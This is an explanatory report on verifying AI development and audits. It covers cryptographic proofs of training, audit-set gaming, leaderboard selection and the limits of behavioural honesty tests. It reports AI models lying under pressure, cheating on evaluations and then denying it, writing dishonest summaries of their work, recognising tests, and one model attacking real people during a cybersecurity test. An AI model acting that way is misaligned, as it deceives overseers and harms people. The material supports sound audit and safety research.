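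At every training step, the developer seals six sets of intermediate values for each layer of the model. It links these seals in a chain so that it can't replace one later. All the arithmetic has to be exactly repeatable, so the developer must use software settings that make the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order.

The developer produces all of these seals itself, and could in principle invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. A large run splits the work across many servers that constantly exchange results, so the auditor can check the seals independently by attaching a device to the cables between the servers. The device records a fingerprint of the traffic, which the developer's sealed values must match. A cheaper version uses network cards that sign their own measurements, but the auditor then has to trust the cards' maker. Neither version records the traffic between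 GPUs inside a single server.

The auditor uses its own random seed to choose which steps to check. It seals the seed before training begins and opens it only after the developer's chain is final, so the developer can't know in advance which steps will be checked. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the weights, repeats the calculation and passes the values to a public checking program. The program confirms that the values match the seals and recalculates a random selection of them. If it recalculates 4,605 entries from a table of results, the chance of missing a change to 1% of the table's entries is about 10<sup>−20</sup>. The developer then sends the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the program accepted the values, which keeps the weights, data and architecture secret. The program checks the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the developer doesn't have to switch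 to a whole-number version of the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on a training budget of $100 million:

| Part of the design | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Sealing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
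| Answering the auditor's challenges | About 0.33% | Estimated for one mix of checks |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Total | About 2–10% | Mostly unmeasured, and never tested at full scale |

They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use. Their first target is a model with only a million weights, and they say that failure there would mean redesigning the protocol. Another problem is that a run of this size would have perhaps 100 to 1,000 silent chip errors. Each would look the same as deliberate tampering, so an honest developer could fail a check.

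The design also leaves out much of how developers now build leading models. It doesn't yet cover training runs spread over several data centres, mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their parts) or reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can add each of these later. Until they do, a developer could at best prove the first phase of training, and only for a type of model it may no longer make. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), the programme of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, also lists the scaling of zero-knowledge proofs and the security of partial replays as open research questions.

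### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a developer departs from the plan in a fraction *f* of the steps. A check on one step chosen at random lands on an unaltered step with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditor makes *k* independent checks, they all land on unaltered steps with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one altered step is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

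If the developer altered 1,000 of a million training steps (0.1%), 3,000 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>) of finding at least one. If it altered a single step, the same checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check 950,000 different steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this limit and call their scheme "detection-grade", meaning that it should catch widespread cheating but can't exclude one well-chosen change.

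Whether a small change matters depends on what the developer is claiming. A developer that wants to stay under a computing limit gains little from one extra step. Large departures are easy to find. For example, if the developer trained on twice as much data as it had sealed, seven random checks of the inputs would have about a 99% chance of exposing it. If it added a tenth more, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance.

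Liu and Sharma cite research which found that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as models and their datasets grow. The altered fraction *f* therefore shrinks as the run gets longer, and a fixed number of checks becomes less likely to find an altered update. Checking a fixed share of the updates avoids this problem. If the system replays each update with a probability of 1%, it has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of 300 altered updates, however long the run is, but a single altered update still has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

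Cost also limits the number of checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so 3,000 complete checks would cost $42 million, or 42% of the training budget. Their cheaper mix of checks includes only ten complete ones. The rest examine part of a step, usually a single operation for about $12, and would detect an altered step only if the alteration showed up in that part.

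### What a perfect proof would leave open

If all thirteen problems were solved and the developer could prove every step of its run, the auditor would know that the sealed plan, applied to the sealed data and initial weights, produced this model. But the seal would be just as valid for data that the developer had no right to use. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion samples used in training the image generator Stable Diffusion. A developer could have sealed that dataset and proved that it trained on nothing else.

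Random inspection of the data would probably have missed the material. By the same formula, 3,000 samples would have had about a 0.06% chance of including one of the 1,008 instances, and a 95% chance would have required around 15 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, flags less than a stated share of the dataset. This would be useful for content the classifier recognises, but it wouldn't show whether patients had agreed to the use of their medical files. Someone would have to examine the consent forms to establish that.

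The sealed dataset may also omit some of what shaped the model. The initial weights could come from an earlier run on other data, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not cover the origin of those weights in their security theorem. The developer could generate the weights from a public random seed by a published rule, so that anyone can confirm they contain no earlier training. Text written by another model raises a similar problem, because that model learned from data that may not be in the sealed dataset.

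The insurer would face this problem if its supplier had bought a general language model and fine-tuned it on medical requests. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that connects the final model to a fingerprint of the starting weights, a commitment to the fine-tuning data and a record of the settings. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 17 to 31 seconds per step. The proof would cover the supplier's fine-tuning, but the company that made the general model would have to prove separately how it was trained. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that models often have several ancestors from different organisations, and that existing tools for signing software records can't represent this ancestry.

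A proof about one training run also can't show that the developer didn't carry out another on machines it never declared. The insurer could at least confirm that the model it uses came from the declared run, by checking that the commitment to the final weights matches the one in the proofs of inference.

Most importantly, the proof does not show how the model behaves. Suppose the training data contains decisions by doctors who often wrongly refused treatment for a rare disease. Even if the developer follows its plan perfectly and every step of the proof is valid, the model learns to refuse treatment too.

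Liang and colleagues certify a score for the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The auditor chooses the test examples only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what score the committed model achieves. The score could be the difference between the model's error on requests about rare diseases and its error on the rest. The resources needed for the proof don't depend on how long the training took. For inputs of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues put the proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and at 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up measurements of separate components on artificial inputs to get these totals.

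They warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance, since it covers only one score on one set of examples. The insurer's regulator would often still find it more useful than a proof of the whole training run, because it concerns the decisions patients receive. A proof of training costs much more, but is worth it when the rule is about the training itself, such as a limit on computing or a ban on using certain records.

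## Does a model behave in use as it did in the audit?

A certified score describes how a sealed model did on one set of examples. The regulator wants to know how the model will treat the other requests that the insurer's patients send. An auditor can normally generalize from a large random sample because it resembles the population it came from. This reasoning fails if the company sees the sample before it finishes its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could, without breaking any of the cryptography, certify over 99% accuracy on an audit set with a model that was right less than 30% of the time on new cases from the same population.

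### One audit set and every later request

Luck and colleagues also use an insurer as their example. Let *h* be its model and *S* an audit set of *n* requests whose right answers the auditor knows. The auditor measures the error

err<sub>*S*</sub>(*h*) = (number of requests in *S* that *h* decides wrongly) / *n*.

The insurer then proves in zero knowledge that *f*(*h*, *S*) = 1, where *f* equals 1 if err<sub>*S*</sub>(*h*) is no more than an agreed limit *t*, such as 5%, and 0 otherwise. The auditor, however, cares about *D*, the whole mix of requests that the insurer receives. The statement the auditor wants is *F*(*h*) = 1, where

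*F*(*h*) = 1 if and only if Pr<sub>*S*′∼*D*</sub>[*f*(*h*, *S*′) = 1] > *p*.

If someone drew another audit set *S*′ at random from the same mix of requests, the model would pass again with probability greater than *p*.

A model can satisfy *f* on the audit set without satisfying *F*, because *f* depends only on the model's answers to the requests in *S*. Suppose the audit set has 1,000 requests and the insurer decides a million a year. Two models could give identical answers to those 1,000 and opposite answers to the other 999,000. A proof of *f*(*h*, *S*) = 1 would be equally valid for both, though at most one of them can be accurate. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the statement about *S* is true for both models.

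Luck and colleagues model this as a game. The provider sees the audit set, then produces a model and its training data. The provider wins if the model passes the audit, lacks the audited property in the wider population, and serves the provider's own purpose, such as refusing more than 90% of requests. They prove that a provider using decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can win.

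A proof of training doesn't guarantee that a model behaves in use as it did in the audit. The provider can train exactly as it declared but choose the training data dishonestly, and neither proof covers that choice.

### How large the gap can be

The experiments used six public datasets common in fairness research, on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. Luck and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset to stand in for new cases and gave the auditor 1,000 other records (500 for the smallest dataset). They compared honest providers with increasingly dishonest ones and averaged most results over ten runs.

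| What they measured | On the audit set | On new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in the starkest case | Over 99% | Under 30% |
| Difference between the sexes in the rate of favourable decisions | Close to 0 | Close to 100 percentage points |
| Share of cases refused, on employment data | About the same as for an honest model | Approaching 100% |
| Accuracy of a neural network, on employment data | 88.8% | 69.8% |

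In the refusal experiment, the model's true accuracy was still about 60%, because "no" was the right answer in about 60% of cases. An insurer that refused everyone could likewise look moderately accurate if most requests should be refused. The regulator should therefore ask separately how often the model refuses patients who are entitled to treatment.

The evidence is strongest for decision trees, with both a proof and a large measured effect. Luck and colleagues got similar results with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. They call their neural network results preliminary, and the gap there is much smaller, at 19 points. None of the experiments used a large language model, but insurers and banks make many decisions with tree-based models. The effect appeared even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set.

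Luck and colleagues tried to detect the dishonesty with two standard tests of whether the training data look like the audit data. One compares averages, and the other compares how spread out the values are. Neither test gave the auditor a usable warning. They prove that a broad class of similar comparisons would also fail. They doubt that other statistical tests would do better, but leave that question open.

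Luck and colleagues also examined certificates of differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much influence on the finished model. Developers usually provide it by adding random noise during training, and a certificate can show that they added the noise correctly. The calculation behind the guarantee relies on assumptions about the training data, which the provider chooses. The researchers show that a provider can hold a valid certificate for a model with far weaker privacy than the certificate states. The provider can do this without knowing anything about an audit set.

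### Which published schemes are affected

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six certify accuracy, and their designers suggest or allow testing on public datasets. These three are safe only if the auditor withholds the test data until the provider has sealed its model. The other three depend on data that the provider supplies. Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA check fairness, and Confidential-DPproof certifies private training. Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote the critique, also helped design two of these three.

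The remaining schemes avoid the problem in different ways. Kang and colleagues' scheme makes the provider seal its model before the customer reveals the test, and each side puts down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. *FairProof* (2024) uses no audit set and instead gives each customer a certificate for their own case, with a cautious estimate of how consistently the model treats people like them. *FairProof* offers no assurance before the model goes into use, because there are no customers yet.

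OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), first checks a model's fairness on a fixed dataset, then keeps checking it on customers' real queries. Its designers acknowledge that a dishonest provider may choose any dataset for the first check. Luck and colleagues consider that check vulnerable in this case, but still count OATH as resistant because the auditor can rely on the later checks. Those checks depend on the provider, the customers and the auditor not colluding.

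The nine schemes are a selection, so six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. Luck and colleagues also stress that the cryptography in these schemes is correct. The designers proved what they set out to prove, but readers could easily think they proved more.

### Sealing the model before choosing the test

The remedy is mostly a matter of order, and Luck and colleagues call it "commit-sample-prove":

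1. The insurer finishes its model and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor draws *n* requests at random from the mix the model will face, establishes the right answers, and sends the requests to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the sealed model's error on those requests is below the pass mark.
4. The auditor certifies the commitment, and each later decision carries a proof of inference against it.

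This order makes the audit set independent of the model, so ordinary statistics apply again. Liang and colleagues also use it for their certified scores. Some of the vulnerable schemes can adopt this order without changing their proofs.

A model's error on a sample can differ from its true error, so Luck and colleagues allow a margin *δ*. The model passes if its measured error is at most *t* + *δ*, and a pass shows, with high probability, that its true error is at most *t* + 2*δ*. With a limit of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the pass mark is 7% and the guarantee is 9%. The margin protects an honest insurer whose model has a true error of 5% but is tested on an unusually hard sample of requests. A regulator that can't accept a true error above 5% would have to set the pass mark at 3%, and an insurer would then need a true error of about 1% to be confident of passing.

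### How many new cases does the auditor need?

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a random sample is likely to mislead. For a model fixed before the auditor draws the sample,

Pr(|err<sub>*S*</sub>(*h*) − err<sub>*D*</sub>(*h*)| ≥ *δ*) ≤ 2*e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>,

where err<sub>*D*</sub>(*h*) is the model's true error over all requests. Suppose the auditor wants to be 99% confident that the measured error is within 2 percentage points of the true one. Then *δ* = 0.02, and the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. Solving for *n* gives

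*n* ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.02²) = 5.298 / 0.0008 ≈ 6,623.

The number of cases needed doesn't depend on whether the insurer handles 100,000 requests a year or 100 million. Greater confidence requires fairly few extra cases. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 for a risk below 0.1% with the same margin. At 99% confidence, halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of cases, to about 26,500. With only 1,000 cases, the margin at that confidence is 5.1 points, so a measured error rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate of 8%. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any true error rate. Sharper formulas need fewer cases when errors are rare.

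Proving the result of such an audit may cost less than establishing the right answer to each request. The cheapest full proofs, which don't hide the model's weights, cost 6.4 cents a decision, so 6,623 of them would cost about $424. If a doctor took ten minutes to establish each right answer, the audit would need about 1,100 hours of doctors' time.

Fairness takes more data, because the auditor is estimating two rates and comparing them. For the difference in approval rates between two groups, Luck and colleagues bound the chance of an error of 2*δ* or more by

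4*e*<sup>−2*mδ*²</sup>,

where *m* is the number of cases in the smaller group. To be 99% confident of measuring the difference to within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs *δ* = 0.01 and therefore about 30,000 cases from the smaller group. If the audit set contains only 50 patients with a rare disease, this formula allows the measured difference to be wrong by as much as 49 points. An audit that is large enough to check overall accuracy may therefore reveal almost nothing about the patients most at risk of unequal treatment. The auditor would have to seek out their cases deliberately.

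### Why an auditor shouldn't reuse a test

The insurer normally sees the audit set when it proves the score, since it has to run the model on those requests. If the auditor reuses the same requests next year, the insurer can take them into account when it builds its next model. The new model is then no longer independent of the test, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a known public dataset or reuses a test that the provider has largely learned.

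Reusing the same requests weakens the guarantee even when nobody learns what they are. Suppose 100 companies each submit a model without having seen anyone's results, and the auditor tests them all on the same 6,623 requests. The risk of a misleading score is at most 1% for each model, but the upper bound on the risk that at least one of the 100 scores is misleading is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To be 99% confident in all 100 scores, the auditor would need ln(2 × 100/0.01) / 0.0008, or about 12,380 requests. If companies adjust their models after seeing scores, even 12,380 requests are too few to give that guarantee, because the models now depend on the test.

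The auditor can collect new data for each audit, which is expensive. It can also use secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The insurer would then never see the questions, but the calculation would be more complicated. Or the auditor can keep checking real requests as they come in, as OATH does. Luck and colleagues leave a detailed comparison of these options to later work.

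*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) instead tries to certify generalisation, meaning how well a model's performance carries over to cases it hasn't seen. If this worked reliably, auditors might need fewer new cases. But the verifier would still have to ask who chose the data behind the certificate, since a model can generalise well from data that don't resemble the insurer's patients.

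### What new test data can't settle

The guarantee covers requests drawn from *D*, but the mix of requests changes. Suppose the audit correctly finds an error rate of 3%. Then a new drug is launched, requests for it grow to a fifth of the total, and the model gets half of them wrong. The overall error rate rises to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4%, although the insurer is still using the sealed model and the certificate is still valid. The regulator can deal with this by giving certificates an expiry date and repeating the audit whenever the mix of requests shifts.

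The auditor also needs a sample that comes from *D*, which means getting the requests from hospitals or a complete log, not from the insurer's own selection. Even then, the sample will miss patients who never file a request because their doctor expects a refusal. The answers the auditor treats as correct could also be wrong. If the auditor takes them from the insurer's past decisions, a model that repeats the insurer's old mistakes will score perfectly.

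Commit-sample-prove doesn't fix the privacy certificate, either. Differential privacy depends on the training data, which the provider must choose before any audit, and no set of new requests would show how well the model protects those records. Luck and colleagues suggest that trusted outsiders could vouch for the training data. For example, each patient could sign their own record, and the insurer could prove that every record it used has a valid signature from a different person. They haven't worked out how to do this efficiently or proved that it would stop more general forms of the problem.

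### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators met a similar problem with car emissions. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an official emissions test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that about 482,000 cars in the United States might be affected. It also cited a newspaper report in which officials said the company had admitted using the software.

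The laboratory results were genuine, but the tests sampled the wrong conditions. A cryptographic seal on the software would have made no difference, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. Testing more cars in the same laboratory wouldn't have helped either, since they all would have passed. In the notation above, regulators had measured *f* on a standard test, while the law was meant to protect people who breathed the air on ordinary roads.

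Measurements of normal driving exposed the difference. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that doubts about the cars' emissions on the road came from an independent study in 2014, which a West Virginia University team carried out with the International Council on Clean Transportation. EPA and California's regulator then found the software. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA wrote to tell manufacturers it was adding checks for such devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

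The insurer's regulator could do the same. AI models can sometimes recognise a test too, so audit requests should arrive through the same channel and in the same form as any other request. The regulator could also ask independent doctors to review a selection of decisions that patients have already received, when it is too late for the insurer to treat those cases differently.

### Picking the best of 27 models

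A company can also get a misleading score by testing many models and publishing the best result, even if it tailors none of them to the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Visitors type a question, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the reply they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests.

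Singh and colleagues analysed data on two million contests and found that some companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model. Before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard. Google had ten between January and March. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each score contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the company picks the version with the most good luck. If *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>27</sub> are the measured scores, then

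E[max(*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>27</sub>)] > E[*b*<sub>*k*</sub>] for every *k*.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±20 points, which means a standard error of about 10. If 27 equally good versions were scored with that standard error, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, chance alone would put the highest score about 2.0 standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value on average.

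LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard, rejected much of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that picks the highest score benefits from that noise. LMArena's objection to the study's simulation was stronger. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27.

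*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's case, adds that some of the simulated gain came from choosing a version that really was better, which is one purpose of a benchmark. That is a fair point about what the leaderboard's voters prefer, but the version they prefer may be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test did not represent the live leaderboard because it used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

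The two sides also disagreed about fairness between companies. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few favoured companies seemed to know about private testing. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports that LMArena also said developers couldn't choose which score to disclose, because the leaderboard showed only released models' scores. But a company that sees its private scores before deciding which version to release is still choosing which score to disclose.

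Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had achieved all the scores a buyer saw.

LMArena (2025) changed its rules in September. Under the new policy, a model tested privately before release carries a "preliminary" score until it has received enough new votes after release. The site also began to list the models it had retired. As in commit-sample-prove, the company has to settle on one version before the new votes arrive, and luck in the earlier votes can't affect them. Arena (2026), as the organisation is now called, kept the preliminary-score rule in its policy of April 2026. That policy also requires companies that offer a model on the site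 before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Companies may still test several versions, and the site still sends the private results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions, for example three at a time.

The insurer could use the same approach in a properly sealed audit. Suppose it has 27 models, each with a true error rate of 6%, and the regulator passes any model that errs on at most 5% of 1,000 new requests. Each model has roughly a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>27</sup>, or about 94%. The insurer could seal every model before its test, withdraw those that fail, and present a genuine certificate for one that passed. If each test used 6,623 requests, the chance that any of the 27 would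 pass would be below 1%. The regulator should also record every attempt before drawing the requests, so that the insurer can't hide the failures.

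## Can tests show that a model is honest?

A sealed model that makes few mistakes on new requests is accurate, but it may still be dishonest. Suppose the insurer's model sends a patient a letter saying that her policy excludes a treatment it covers. If the model misread the policy, the letter is inaccurate but honest. If the model answers correctly whenever it is asked neutrally about the policy, and incorrectly only when its instructions stress keeping costs down, the letter is a lie. The patient loses the treatment either way, but making the model more capable would probably fix only the misreading.

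### Separating lies from mistakes

Many tests of honesty really measure accuracy, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark*. Their own test compares a model's statement *S* with its belief *B*, and the belief with the truth *T*:

- The model is accurate if *B* = *T*.
- The model lies if *S* ≠ *B* and it intends the reader to accept *S*.

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so MASK treats the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie as its belief. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, then answers neutral questions about the same fact. A second language model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest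 Language Models* (2025) lists the six forms of pressure that MASK uses. In one, the model privately receives the facts along with an instruction to tell users a different story. In another, it has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Ten leading models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' labels in 86.4% of the 150 examples they checked by hand, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

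MASK's scoring also misses some kinds of dishonesty. It doesn't count an evasive reply as a lie, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. It also ignores omissions, such as a refusal letter that never mentions the patient's right to appeal. Most seriously, it catches only models that stop lying when the pressure is removed. If a model gave the same false answer to the neutral questions and to the pressured one, *S* would equal *B*, and MASK would count the answer as an honest mistake.

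### Newer tests of honesty

Anthropic still included MASK in a 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), alongside tests for invented facts and false premises. Other recent tests check whether AI agents describe their own work honestly. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's newest models were slightly more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing what they had done, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

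The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated on some of them. When asked afterwards, the models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitoring software may have missed some cases.

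These scores come from different tasks and definitions, so they can't be combined to rank models by honesty. They show that developers can greatly reduce particular kinds of dishonesty, and that asking a model whether it behaved well is a poor substitute for checking what it did.

### From honest answers to the absence of a hidden aim

One lie is enough to show that a model sometimes lies, but it is much harder to show that a model has no hidden aim. The insurer's model might have learned to keep payouts low while giving medical reasons for its refusals, and it might do this only for the most expensive treatments or only when nobody seems to be checking.

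*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of behaviour can show that a model is honest. Such a test records only what the model writes or does. A model that hides an aim throughout the test leaves the same record as a model without that aim, so even a longer record can't be used to distinguish them.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the claim goes further than the structure of the evidence supports. A fragile claim may still be true. Suppose the insurer announces that its model has no hidden preference for refusals, citing 10,000 private tests that the model passed. Publishing the tests and letting the regulator repeat them would make the check reproducible. The claim would still be fragile, because it is about the model's aim and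 the tests only provide evidence about its answers.

Hubinger (2023) argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that anyone who relies on ordinary behavioural tests needs a separate reason to believe that the model isn't gaming them, and more of the same tests can't supply that reason.

The argument is airtight only for a model that conceals its aim perfectly. Real models may slip, and then a pass carries some information.

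### How much is a pass worth?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model has a hidden aim. After a pass, the probability of *H* is

P(*H* | pass) = P(pass | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(pass | *H*) P(*H*) + P(pass | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

Say the regulator starts with a 10% suspicion. An honest model passes the test 95% of the time, because even honest models make mistakes, and a model that conceals an aim passes 90% of the time. Then

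P(*H* | pass) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.090 / 0.945 ≈ 9.5%.

The pass has lowered the regulator's suspicion by half a percentage point. Everything depends on how differently the two kinds of model behave in the test, as these invented figures show:

| How often a model with a hidden aim passes | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
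| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 10.4% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the concealing model is more careful than the honest one, so a pass makes the regulator slightly more suspicious. The test doesn't show which row applies, so a regulator who doesn't already know can't tell what a pass means.

More tests help if the results are independent. If a dishonest model passes each test 90% of the time and an honest one 95%, 45 passes in a row would bring the suspicion of dishonesty below 1%. But an honest model would have only about a 10% chance of passing all 45. The results are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that detects one test will probably detect others like it.

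Other evidence can justify less suspicion before the test begins. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment itself. One limitation the report lists is that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

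### Models that suspect a test

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. If a model with a hidden aim behaved exactly like an honest one whenever it suspected a test, tests could reveal a difference only when it didn't suspect one.

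However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for a link between the two. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

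Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, declined to draw a conclusion about the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo didn't believe its results gave much evidence about alignment. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that Mythos later recognised tests without mentioning them in its written reasoning, so counting such remarks understates how often models recognise tests.

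Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

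Confusion of this kind makes a pass even weaker evidence of honesty. If it cut an honest model's pass rate to 60%, while a concealing model worked out what the testers wanted and still passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a model is concealing something from 10% to about 14%. The test in the OpenAI study still helped to compare models, even though it got the rate wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

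Failed tests also remain informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

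### What laws presume and what testers can reach

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that outside testers normally get. For that access they took what organisations such as AISI and Apollo could routinely obtain under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, which was mostly the ability to question a model and read its answers. The distance between the access that a law's evidence assumes and the access that testers have is what they call the "audit gap". Some of their ratings were:

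| Law or guideline | Evidence it generally assumes | Can outsiders check the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural tests | Yes for specified properties such as bias, partly for the rest |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Behavioural tests | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly, with special access |
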